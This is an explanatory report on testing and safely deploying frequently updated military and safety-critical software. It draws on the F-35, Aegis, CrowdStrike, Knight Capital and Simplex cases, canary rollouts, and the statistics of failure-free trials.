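Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, planned to deliver the first aircraft with the new TR-3 hardware in July 2023, but the software did not work properly on it. The armed services refused the aircraft, and the company parked them. To make the software more stable, the programme disabled combat functions that older F-35s already had. In July 2024 the services began to accept aircraft with this shortened version for training.

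By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 aircraft that could not fight, according to GAO. DOT&E counted only 158 aircraft with the new hardware by the end of September, perhaps because it left out those for allied countries. It reported that the American services had yet to receive a combat-capable one. The programme judged two successive versions of the new software unsuitable for operational testing and planned to begin that testing with a third. It had hoped to start installing software with limited combat functions in July 2025, but in June 2026 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* stated that the newer jets still could not fly in combat. The article also cited a GAO footnote in which Air Force officials attributed part of the fleet's lower readiness in 2025 to accepting unfinished aircraft.

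Programme officials told GAO that leaving potentially more than 100 fighters parked at the contractor's facilities was too risky. Accepting the jets moved them out of storage, let pilots train on them and gave Lockheed Martin time to fix the software. The programme withheld about $5 million per aircraft, to be paid in stages as the company met conditions such as showing that the weapons worked. Lieutenant General Michael Schmidt, who led the programme, stressed in Army Times' *Key tests for latest F-35s will begin in 2026* that pilots could use all the newly delivered jets for training flights, including combat training.

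These are reasonable arguments for accepting aircraft that already exist, but a weaker defence of the plan that produced them. GAO pointed out that the programme kept planning for high production rates although the new hardware and software were not ready, which helped to create the queue of parked aircraft. In a reply to GAO reported by KERA News (2025), Lockheed Martin called the F-35 "combat proven" and promised to "continue fielding Block 4 capabilities". The claim that the F-35 is combat proven applies to the aircraft as a whole and does not cover the new configuration. The promise about Block 4 fits poorly with DOT&E's finding that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, both the programme office and the company maintained that testing and readiness were improving.

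#### Faults that appear in service

Some problems with the F-35 emerged only after squadrons had the aircraft. In fiscal 2024 a Marine Corps squadron in California found production faults in newly delivered jets that factory inspectors should have caught. GAO found that Lockheed Martin had asked over the years to deliver aircraft with 830 distinct major departures from the contract's specifications, and that 475 remained open in March 2025. Officials blamed most of them on the decision to develop and produce the F-35 at the same time. Many involve parts that crack, corrode or wear out early, so they illustrate the problems of building hardware before testing ends more than those of updating software.

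Software failures in service are harder to count. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system does not log these resets automatically, and pilots seldom report them because the process is cumbersome. According to DOT&E, only the contractor's engineers could identify them at the time of the fiscal 2024 article, using proprietary tools. The official reliability figures therefore omit much of the instability that testers most need to know about. DOT&E has repeatedly asked the programme to record resets automatically. Without such records, developmental and operational testers can learn little from the hundreds of F-35s that fly every week.

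Realistic testing of how the software behaves in large battles has also fallen behind. Testers do some of this work in a simulator, which needs a separate model of each software version. The model for 30R08 was due for formal approval for operational testing in early fiscal 2027, more than three years after the software's planned release. Frequent releases also take up the time of specialist cyber testers, who were already in short supply. DOT&E warned that units would receive capabilities without full cyber testing until the Pentagon had more of these teams. The following year, the F-35 team carried out only three of its nine planned cyber events, mainly because it had lost staff.

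Unfinished processors and unstable software caused most of the delay in the F-35's testing. Running developmental and operational tests in strict sequence would probably have left the operational testers waiting even longer, so the case does not show that armed forces should separate the two. It also shows how little authority operational testers have over fielding. Their "stop test" order halted their own tests of the older software, but the programme and the services decided whether to accept newer aircraft that the testers had not yet tested.

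The programme is now adopting a faster schedule for the software that manages maintenance on the ground. It plans to release a version every six months, although each will take about 18 months to develop. If it keeps to that schedule, engineers will usually have three versions in progress at once, and a fault that users find in one may already be present in the next two.

### Fixes sent to ships during the war with Iran

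The Navy gives a more favourable account of rapid updates. *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports an April 2026 talk by Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, head of the office responsible for the combat systems on Navy ships. Dickinson called the chance to see how the systems were performing "an absolute gift" and said that three years of operations, from the Red Sea to Operation Epic Fury against Iran, had shortened the time between noticing a weakness and sending a correction to a deployed ship.

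His main example was defence against drones. The Navy identified a gap, experimented with a solution, built the fleet's confidence in it and sent it to ships at sea. He said the Navy did this without lowering its standards for performance or safety. He also said that automated testing and virtualised systems, which let engineers run a ship's software without the ship, provided the data to judge quickly whether an update was ready.

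This is plausible and fits the earlier reports of Aegis fixes reaching the Red Sea within weeks, but it is the programme's own account of its success. Dickinson did not say how many updates there were, what faults followed them or how often crews had to return to an older version. As in the Red Sea, the corrections could be changes to tactics as well as to software, so it is hard to tell which helped. The data he described come largely from the pipeline, which can show that new code runs correctly on a virtual ship but provides weaker evidence of how a watch team will use it under attack.

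DOT&E's latest annual report is only a partial check on what Dickinson said, because it covers a period that ended more than six months before he spoke. DOT&E's doubts about an older version of Aegis do not contradict him, because a recent correction may still work well. But the repeated delays in testing Aegis suggest that fixes can reach ships quickly even when independent evidence about them is slow to arrive. A useful trial would compare how crews perform with the drone defences before and after the update, with similar targets and the same tactics. The Navy could run it on ships returning from deployment without delaying the next urgent fix.

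### When the software changes before the report appears

A slow evaluation can also misrepresent software that developers have since revised. In 2019 two US Army generals complained about a forthcoming DOT&E report on the Command Post Computing Environment, a system that gives commanders and their staff a shared map and planning tools. They expected the report to find the system "not effective". In Breaking Defense's *Army Wrestles With Testers Over Network Upgrades*, Major General Peter Gallagher said the report's data were seven months old and the developers had revised the software two or three times since. Major General David Bassett said he believed that functions added in the past three months addressed many of the shortcomings.

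Bassett also complained that the testers judged the system against the Army's eventual goals, when commanders had to choose between an imperfect new system and an older one that was worse. He had seen the same problem with the Paladin, a self-propelled howitzer. An inspector criticised its new fire-suppression system because it could not put out burning propellant. According to Bassett, nothing could do that, and the old vehicle had no fire extinguisher.

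The testers also had a reasonable argument. Gallagher acknowledged that early versions had produced mixed results and had struggled to support larger operations, a serious weakness in a system designed to run them. The generals said later versions had fixed the problems, but this had not yet been confirmed. Gallagher said the Army was working with DOT&E on a review that could establish how much of the criticism was still true. Although old test results are evidence only about the version tested, a developer's assurance cannot replace testing the new one. If testers had to withdraw their findings whenever developers changed the system, a programme could avoid criticism by releasing updates often enough.

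The Army deployed the system despite the criticism. DOT&E published its reports on the system in June 2019 and December 2021, and the Army made full-deployment decisions for the first two increments in fiscal 2019 and 2022. In 2023, the Army restructured the programme around more frequent software releases and reduced the next planned operational test to a cyber test. In that test, the newer version performed the same as its predecessor against simulated attackers. DOT&E stopped overseeing the programme in July 2025.

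The generals were right about timing, and the problem was not limited to their programme. JITC tested a billing component of the military's electronic health records in fiscal 2023, but DOT&E did not publish its report until February 2025. By then the component had reached every major military medical facility, and the programme had already addressed several of the findings. DOT&E still wanted another test because nobody had independently confirmed that the changes worked.

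The Department of Defense's December 2024 manual addresses part of Bassett's complaint. The department now tells testers to streamline their reports so that they appear in time for each release, and to use live dashboards of test data. It still asks testers to judge whether the system is effective and suitable, but does not require them to compare it with the version it would replace. For a system already in service, the person deciding on an update needs that comparison most. A report could provide both the judgement and the comparison by naming the version tested, comparing it with the old one and marking which findings testers have since rechecked.

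### Crews who must relearn the system

When an update changes what users see or do, they have to learn the change. A deployed crew can't go back to a classroom as a crew at home can, so it has to learn between watches, perhaps from a few pages of notes. If an update moves a control or changes the meaning of an alarm, a sailor in a hurry may act from habit, and two watch teams on one ship may briefly have different ideas of how the radar behaves. A rollback creates the same problem, because everyone has to return to a procedure they have just stopped using.

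Department of Defense testers must assess whether a programme has an adequate process for updating training and documents in every development cycle, and whether the system is usable and its workload manageable. These qualities are harder to measure than processor speed. According to DOT&E, surveys are often the only means of evaluating operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Relying on surveys is a weakness when updates arrive quickly, because operators who are busy learning a new release have little time to answer questions about the previous one.

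The billing component is a well-documented example of training falling behind, though in clinics rather than on ships. The new software gave front-desk staff extra responsibilities that their training had not prepared them for. They could register patients but often failed to record details that the billing staff needed, so other people had to correct the claims by hand. DOT&E judged the component unsuitable because of poor usability and insufficient training. An automated check of the registration screen might well have missed the problem, since the screen accepted what the staff typed. Testers saw the error only when they followed the work from one person to the next.

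Testers have also found gaps in training for Aegis, and a mistake of this kind on a warship could do more harm than a delayed bill. F-35 pilots who train on new aircraft with disabled combat functions face a similar problem. They gain flying hours, but they will have to learn those functions when the software arrives.

A programme can reduce the burden on users by separating changes they will notice from those they will not. Engineers can release a correction to a radar's signal processing as soon as it is ready if it does not affect the displays or procedures. They can hold changes to the controls for a quieter period, when users have time to practise. A change that users do not notice may still require a briefing if it makes the radar better at detecting one type of target and worse at another.

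Another option is to let users choose when to install an upgrade. Headquarters that use the Global Command and Control System – Joint have this choice, so they can avoid relearning the system during a crisis. But different headquarters may then run different versions at the same time, and testers have to check that all of them still work together.

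## How can a new version run in a live system without endangering it?

Tests before release never find every fault, so engineers also limit the harm a new version can do once it reaches a live system. They can run it without acting on its output, release it to a few users first, keep the old version ready to restore, or surround it with simpler software that can override it. These methods protect different people and catch different faults, and engineers often combine them.

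### Running the new version without using its output

If the destroyer's new radar software ran in shadow mode, both versions would process the same echoes, but the crew would see only the old version's tracks.

The idea of running a new version on live data before its output is used dates back to at least 1995, when *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi) made it one stage in replacing control software while a factory keeps running. The system starts the new program, gives it live data and monitors its output until that output settles down. It waits because the new program lacks the history that the old one has built up. The system then turns off the old program's output and turns on the new one's. In a doctoral thesis on updating safety-critical systems that must keep running, Mugarza Inchausti proposes a similar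 "quarantine mode" and adds a control gate, because an auditor has to approve the switch.

A shadow version poses little risk to users as long as engineers keep it separate from the live one. If the two share a processor, the shadow version can slow the live one down. A shadow copy of a billing program that still has access to the mail server will send every customer a second bill.

Shadow mode reveals crashes, slow responses and disagreements between the two versions under the full variety of live conditions. If the versions disagree about 100 of 100,000 radar tracks, someone has to find out what those 100 objects were to know which version was right. Comparing the versions also won't reveal errors they share, such as both missing the same drone.

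A more serious limitation is that the new version has no effect on anyone. The crew never hears its false alarms, so the test can't show whether they would grow tired of them. Opponents react only to what the ship does under the old software. If the new version would have detected a drone 30 seconds earlier, the ship might have fired earlier and the drone's operator might have changed course, but the recording contains only what happened after the old software's later detection.

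The same problem affects control software, where each output changes the next input. New braking software might start to brake a second before the old version does. In shadow mode that command has no effect and the car keeps its speed, so from then on the new software is responding to a situation it would have avoided. Engineers can use shadow mode to learn whether a new version is stable and gives plausible answers, but they eventually have to let someone use it to learn how it performs.

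### Releasing it to a small group first

Engineers call the first users or machines in a staged rollout the canary group, after the birds that miners once carried to detect gas. If the group has no trouble for a set time, engineers release the version to a larger group. The canary group bears most of the risk, but it also shows how people react to the new version, which shadow mode cannot do.

A staged rollout works best for faults that appear quickly and on most machines. It can miss faults that develop slowly or depend on scale. The Patriot batteries in the Gulf War lost their targets only after about 20 hours of continuous running, so an eight-hour stage would have ended before the failure appeared. A new version that contacts a central server twice as often causes no difficulty until most machines have it. The canary group, which receives the update first, must also be large enough to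 reveal rare faults and varied enough to resemble the remaining machines. A software company that uses only its own employees' laptops will learn little about old machines in a hospital.

#### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The company updates Falcon by releasing new versions of the program, which it calls the sensor, and by sending out small files that describe the behaviour of new attacks. The files contain data and no program code, so the company can send them quickly. Until July 2024, it sent them without a staged rollout.

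CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new sensor version added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every file accepted any value in the 21st field, because the sensor did not need to read that field. This was true of the files in the company's 12 automated test cases and the first few files it sent to customers.

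On 19 July CrowdStrike sent a file that required a particular value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20 values, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's separate program for checking files before release was also written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that by then it had sent more than 8 million Windows machines into a cycle of crashing and restarting; Microsoft estimated about 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they do not use this file.

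Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Part of Falcon loads early when Windows starts, to catch attacks that begin before other programs run. An affected machine therefore tended to crash again before it could download a correction, and technicians often had to delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July, compared with before the update. Those percentages include machines that never crashed, so technicians had probably repaired a smaller share of the crashed machines.

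Even a small canary group would almost certainly have revealed this fault, because a machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity. But a machine that keeps crashing can't report its crashes, so whoever checked the group would have had to treat a lack of reports as a warning. A staged rollout would also have delayed protection against new attacks for most customers, but for an ordinary file, an hour's delay is worth accepting to avoid a failure on this scale.

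CrowdStrike now tests each new file on a canary group and then sends it to successively larger groups, collecting data before each step. Customers can choose when and where they receive the files. The company also corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with a specific value. The staged rollout is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it limits the harm from faults nobody has thought of. The others mostly prevent the kinds of faults CrowdStrike has already had. CrowdStrike's findings do not explain why it had not staged these files before.

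### Keeping the old version ready

Engineers can make a rollback faster by leaving the old version installed. In a parallel installation, they set up the new version beside the old one, check that it starts and connects properly, and then redirect traffic to it. If something goes wrong, they redirect the traffic back, which may take only seconds. Every user whose traffic has moved is exposed to the new version, so engineers often move a small share first.

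Operators can return to the old version only while it is still installed. In the procedure Sha and colleagues describe, the system automatically returns to the old programs if any part of the switch fails, but it may destroy them once the switch has succeeded. A fault that appears a day later would then require a fresh installation. Keeping both versions also takes space and equipment. A bank can rent a second set of servers for a week, but a destroyer has no room for a second radar. Its computers may still have room for two copies of the radar's software.

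A single machine can also repair itself by returning to the previous version when an update fails. If each computer had kept the previous CrowdStrike file and returned to it after, say, two failed starts, many could have recovered without a technician. The component that triggers the return has to work even when the updated component has crashed.

A feature switch gives finer control. Engineers install the new code with the new function turned off, then turn it on for chosen users by changing a setting. They can turn it off again without reinstalling anything. The switch limits who is exposed to the new function, but everyone is exposed to mistakes in the surrounding code, which has already changed. Switches also multiply the possible configurations. Ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, and testers are unlikely to try more than a few. When engineers leave unused code behind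 a switch for years, someone may turn it on by accident.

A more basic limit of rollback is that it changes only the software. It can't recall a missile, cancel a completed trade or take back a dose of medicine, and an AI company that returns to an earlier model can't withdraw the advice the later one gave. Data saved since the update can also make rollback difficult. Suppose an update to a hospital's records splits one "allergies" field into separate fields for the drug and the severity of the reaction. After a rollback, the old version may be unable to read the new records. Engineers can restore a backup from before the update and lose everything staff have entered since, or convert the records back and risk losing the severity information. The safest course is to write and test the reverse conversion before releasing the update, or to keep saving records in both formats until nobody expects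 to go back.

### Old and new versions side by side

During a staged rollout or parallel installation, both versions are in use at once. If the machines exchange data, an old component may receive messages from a new one, or the reverse. Testers may have checked each version separately without checking the two together.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because of such a mixture. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

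To prepare for a new trading programme due to open at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August 2012, Knight changed the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. This software ran on eight servers. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. It had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never removed it. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once it had filled an order, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

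The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg on all eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers processed the marked orders correctly. The same flag started Power Peg on the eighth, and it sent out orders continuously because it could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell.

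Knight had two chances to catch the mistake. It installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but the trading programme had not yet opened, so the early servers presumably had no marked orders to process. Staff could learn little from the stages beyond whether the software had installed properly. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with an error message that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

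The attempted rollback made matters worse. While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This restored Power Peg on those servers too, and incoming orders with the flag activated it. Returning to the old version is safe only if everything it interacts with has also been restored, but the flag on the incoming orders still had its new meaning. Removing the flag from the orders might have stopped the losses sooner.

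The SEC pointed out that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode. A new flag could have prevented it too, because the old code would not have responded to it. When two versions must exchange a new kind of message, engineers can also spread the change over several releases. The first release can read both the old and new messages but still sends the old kind. Once someone has confirmed that every machine has it, a second release starts sending the new kind, and a third removes the old code. Each release can then work alongside the one before it, and engineers can go back one release without leaving any machine unable to read the messages it receives.

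The three-step method is slower and depends on knowing which version every machine has. That is easier for a company with eight servers than for a navy whose ships are at sea, or for headquarters that choose their own dates for installing upgrades. Sha and colleagues proposed a stricter alternative for programs that must change together. The system waits until all the new programs are ready, then switches them at the same moment, or as close to it as their clocks allow. This shortens the period of mixed versions but removes the protection of a canary group, because every program changes at once.

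The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The case was the SEC's first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### A simple controller that can take over

Staged rollouts and rollbacks usually rely on someone noticing a fault and reacting in time, but in a moving car or aircraft there may be less than a second to react. The Simplex architecture makes the reaction automatic. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s to upgrade control software while it runs. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) is a well-known account of the idea.

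Sha and colleagues were worried about factories and defence systems that had stopped upgrading. In one of their examples, a research department improved a product's quality and yield on a pilot plant, but the main factory never adopted the change because the last attempt to modify its control code had shut down the process. A common safeguard is to run the same program on three computers and use the majority's output, but Sha and colleagues explain that this leads to an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty output from those two overrides the correct output from the third.

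Simplex pairs a new, complex and possibly faulty program with one simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting a list. A fast, complicated program sorts the list first, but it can only rearrange the items, not add, delete or change them. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program contains.

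A wrong answer is easy to recognise in sorting. It is much harder to tell in a few milliseconds whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex instead checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the machine had carried out the command. If so, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one; otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

#### A braking example

Suppose that new driving software controls a car and that the fallback can do only one thing, which is to brake in a straight line. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and switching to the fallback takes 0.1 seconds. With speed v, braking a and switching delay δ, the distance it needs is

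v·δ + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.1 + 400/10 = 42 metres

The car covers 2 metres during the switch and 40 metres while braking, so the fallback has to take over at about 42 metres, even if the new software was about to brake properly. If the fallback waited until it was certain that the new software would not brake, the car would be too close to stop.

| Speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Switching delay (s) | Takeover distance (m) |
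|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.1 | 42 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.1 | 93 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 82 |

In practice, engineers have to allow for the worst thing the new software could do before control is switched away from it. If it could make the vehicle accelerate at 3 m/s² during the 0.1 seconds of switching, the takeover distance in the first row would rise to about 43 metres. Any error in measuring the distance to the obstacle adds to that.

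The delay also depends on how often the system checks. Sha and colleagues describe three computers, one that controls the machine and two that monitor it. They report a proof that, once a violation of the safety rules is detectable, another computer takes control within twice the longest interval between checks. To keep the delay to 0.1 seconds, the slowest computer would have to check the car's position at least every 0.05 seconds.

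#### What the method needs

The fallback needs a safe action that works from anywhere inside the boundary. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient request morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the pump can still be safe, since withholding another dose leaves the patient in pain without risking a fatal overdose. The boundary must also be based on something the system can measure in time to act, such as distance, speed or the amount of drug already given.

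The new software must also be unable to interfere with the fallback. In the 1995 design, it can send commands to the machinery only through the safety program. The safety program can have priority on the processor, so that a faulty update can't delay it by using up computing time. If both run on the same operating system, a crash like the one CrowdStrike caused would still disable both. Sha's 2008 paper suggests building the fallback into a separate chip, and *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* describes a case in which engineers verified the decision logic and built it in hardware.

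The early evidence for Simplex comes mainly from demonstrations by its developers. Sha and colleagues built a device that balances an upright pendulum and invited audiences to put any bugs they liked into its control program while it was running. They report that these changes could improve the device's performance but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the method to a process used in making semiconductors. Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for it and a secondary one based on control laws used for over 25 years in the Boeing 747. The sophisticated controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

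Simplex can also protect systems that do not move. Knight Capital had a simple safe action, stopping orders, and a measurable boundary at which to take it. The account that collected its unintended trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. A few lines of separate code that blocked new orders at the limit would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and the programmers writing them would not have needed to know about Power Peg.

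#### Where it fails

The boundary is reliable only if the engineers' model of the machine is accurate. If rain halves the car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the fallback needs 82 metres to stop. A fallback that still takes over at 42 metres will hit the obstacle at about 14 metres per second, or 51 km/h, even though its code is correct. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, point out more generally that physical damage can change how a machine behaves, so the safe region that engineers calculated in advance may no longer be safe. They propose continuously estimating how far the machine's behaviour departs from the model, and switching to a more robust fallback when the difference becomes too large. This method still assumes that the sensors and the parts that move the machine are working.

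A very cautious boundary can make the fallback take over unnecessarily, which can be dangerous. At 20 metres per second, a driver who keeps a two-second gap is 40 metres behind the car ahead. A fallback that treated that car as a stationary obstacle would brake in ordinary traffic, and the car behind might not stop in time. Engineers can allow for the speed of the car ahead, but this makes the check more complicated and harder to verify. Frequent takeovers also keep users from benefiting from the update. Engineers should record each takeover, because a fallback that repeatedly corrects for a faulty update can hide the fault.

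Simplex also guards only against the dangers its designers defined. In the braking example, it would keep the car from hitting the obstacle, but it would not detect that the new software was driving to the wrong city or sending the passengers' locations to a stranger. Similarly, a fallback that keeps an aircraft flying would not have prevented most of the regressions in the F-35's software.

### Run-time safeguards in military guidance

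The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar method, called "runtime assurance". The guidebook covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control, such as uncrewed vehicles. In this method, a deterministic "wrapper" (software that always gives the same response to the same inputs) monitors the autonomous software and can steer the vehicle to a safe condition.

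The wrapper should work with any algorithm that connects to it in the required way, so engineers can replace the software inside it without designing a new safeguard for each update. They still need to check that the boundary suits the new version. For example, an update that allows a drone to fly faster also increases its stopping distance. The guidebook also claims that a wrapper allows testers to try more aggressive manoeuvres and complete tests sooner, but it gives no figures for either benefit.

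The Department of Defense acknowledges that wrappers use computing power, make the system more complex and need testing of their own. It calls defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time "a significant challenge". For a car approaching an obstacle, the boundary depends mainly on distance and speed, but a drone's might depend on its height, speed, battery, the wind, nearby aircraft and whether it is still in contact with its operator. With only ten values for each of six such factors, engineers would have a million combinations to assess.

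The guidebook suggests that machine learning could help to detect unusual behaviour, but learned software is difficult to verify, and Simplex depends on decision logic that engineers have fully verified. A reasonable compromise would be to let a learned detector trigger the fallback early but not let it prevent or delay a takeover that the simple rule requires. The detector's mistakes could then cause unnecessary takeovers, which carry their own risks, but the basic protection would remain.

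War makes it harder to choose a safe action. A drone that malfunctions on a test range can land, but landing in enemy territory may give the enemy the aircraft and its software. A ship's weapon system can safely stop firing during a test, but if it stops during an attack, the crew may die. Because the safe action depends on the situation, a fallback that has to choose it can no longer be simple. The military may then have to leave the decision to a person, who needs enough warning to decide.

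## How much can results from live use prove?

A staged rollout limits harm and also produces evidence, because each mission or machine-hour that a new version completes is a small test of it. But this evidence builds up slowly, and some faults never appear in it.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a new version completes 100 missions without a failure. It may be faultless, but a version that fails on 1 percent of missions would also have a 37 percent chance of completing 100 in a row. A version that fails on 10 percent would have almost no chance. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 percent. They look for the failure rate, p, at which a clean run of n independent trials would happen only 5 percent of the time:

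(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system completes n missions without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean missions the bound is about 3 percent, and anyone who claims a lower failure rate is relying on something other than those missions.

Showing that software fails less than once in 1,000 missions takes about 3,000 missions without a failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts as 29, 299 and 2,995 failure-free trials to show failure rates below 10, 1 and 0.1 percent. A fleet that flies 200 missions a week would need 15 weeks to complete 3,000, and by then a team that releases monthly would have replaced the version three times. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 missions, or nearly 24 weeks.

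Planned tests are usually much smaller. In the early 1980s the US military could afford only 20 operational trials of the Peacekeeper missile, according to the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), a report to the Pentagon on testing systems developed in stages. Even 20 successes would have left an upper bound of 14 percent on the failure rate. The evaluators therefore relied on a model of the missile and fitted each test missile with enough instruments to check the model in detail. If all three live missile events with Aegis Capability Package 22-1 had succeeded, the bound would still be 63 percent.

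The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the use the claim covers. Suppose the 200 weekly missions come from 20 aircraft that each fly the same route ten times, and that an aircraft's ten flights either all succeed or all fail. The fleet then completes only 20 independent trials a week, and the 15 weeks become 150. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a run of successes can also have pessimistic explanations, which an assessor needs other evidence to rule out. For example, the software may have kept succeeding only because it kept meeting the same easy situation.

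Developmental trials may also be easier than real missions. The National Research Council reports that systems typically run two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. If that ratio applied here, 3,000 developmental trials without a failure would support a claim of about one failure in 250 to 500 missions, rather than one in 1,000.

### What a canary group can find

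Engineers can use the same arithmetic to decide how large a canary group should be. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 machine-hours. A group of 1,000 machines runs for 24,000 machine-hours in a day, long enough for an average of 2.4 failures. The chance of seeing none is e^(−2.4), or 9 percent, so the chance of seeing at least one is 91 percent. Watching the group for 30 hours would raise that to 95 percent.

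A fault ten times rarer has only a 21 percent chance of appearing during the day of testing. If the engineers then release the version to a million machines, the fault will occur about 240 times a day.

These figures hold only if engineers can tell which failures the new version caused, and machines also crash for other reasons. Suppose machines in the canary group already crashed once per 5,000 machine-hours with the old version. Engineers would then see, on average, about 4.8 crashes a day with the old version and 7.2 with the faulty one. If they halt the rollout only at ten or more crashes, to avoid false alarms, they will stop the faulty version on the first day only 19 percent of the time. Detailed crash reports help a great deal, because they let engineers separate a new kind of crash from the familiar ones.

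Machine-hours are not always interchangeable either. Running 24,000 machines for one hour gives the same total as running 1,000 for a day, but the one-hour run would not reveal a fault that develops slowly, like the Patriot's.

### Faults that wait for a trigger

Some faults cannot appear until something triggers them. A mistake in handling 29 February will not show up in a rollout in May, however many machines take part.

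Jamming is a more dangerous trigger. Suppose an opponent jams one mission in 1,000 in peacetime, and new radar software fails on half of the jammed missions. The overall failure rate is one in 2,000, so there is a 22 percent chance that 3,000 missions would pass without a failure. If they did, the evaluators would report that the software fails less than once in 1,000 missions, which is true in peacetime. But if war broke out and the opponent jammed every mission, the software would fail on half of them.

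Counting trials separately for each condition would show which conditions have had too little testing. Only about three of the 3,000 missions involved jamming, and three trials without a failure leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate under jamming. A new enemy tactic is even harder to allow for, because the enemy decides when to use it and may wait until the fleet depends on the software.

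Testers have to create stressful conditions deliberately. The National Research Council recommends testing in the most stressful situations in which a force can still barely succeed. Evaluators can then estimate performance in easier conditions by interpolating between results, which is safer than extrapolating from easy conditions to hard ones. Because weather, threat and equipment combine in too many ways to test them all, the council also suggests testing selected pairs of conditions. A few dozen trials of this kind provide little evidence about rare random faults, which live use reveals better, but they can expose a weakness to jamming that would not show up in thousands of quiet patrols.

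### How much evidence an old version lends the new one

Most updates change only a small part of a system. If the old version completed 1,000 missions without a failure and the new one has completed 200, ignoring the older record seems wasteful. But counting that record in full assumes the update broke nothing, which is what the evaluators are testing.

A compromise is to discount the old trials. With a weight of 0.3, 1,000 old trials count as 300 trials of the new version, and adding the 200 actual trials of the new version gives a total of 500. To apply the weight, the evaluator raises the probability of the old results, (1 − p)^1000, to the power 0.3 before combining it with the new results. The choice of weight strongly affects the answer.

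| Weight given to 1,000 clean old trials | Equivalent number of clean trials | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.25% |

The discounted bound is only as reliable as the weight. Suppose the update has raised the true failure rate to 1 percent. The new version would have a 13 percent chance of completing its 200 missions without a failure, and the evaluator would report that the failure rate is below 0.6 percent. So for this version, the "95 percent" bound would be wrong 13 percent of the time.

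#### What could justify the weight

Engineers can decide how much weight to give an earlier version's results partly by looking at what the update changed. If it altered the map display, the radar's record of detecting drones probably still applies, provided that the two share little code. Running both versions on the same recorded inputs can help support this judgement. The organisation's history also helps, since a team that has caused two regressions in 100 updates has more reason to rely on earlier results than one that has caused 20.

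Srivastava proposes a formal version of the first method. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on and a rating of how critical each one is. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor change requires testers to repeat the test, and a small patch to a peripheral component has no effect. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme improves decisions. It also has no rule for the combined effect of many small patches, which matters a great deal for software that changes every week.

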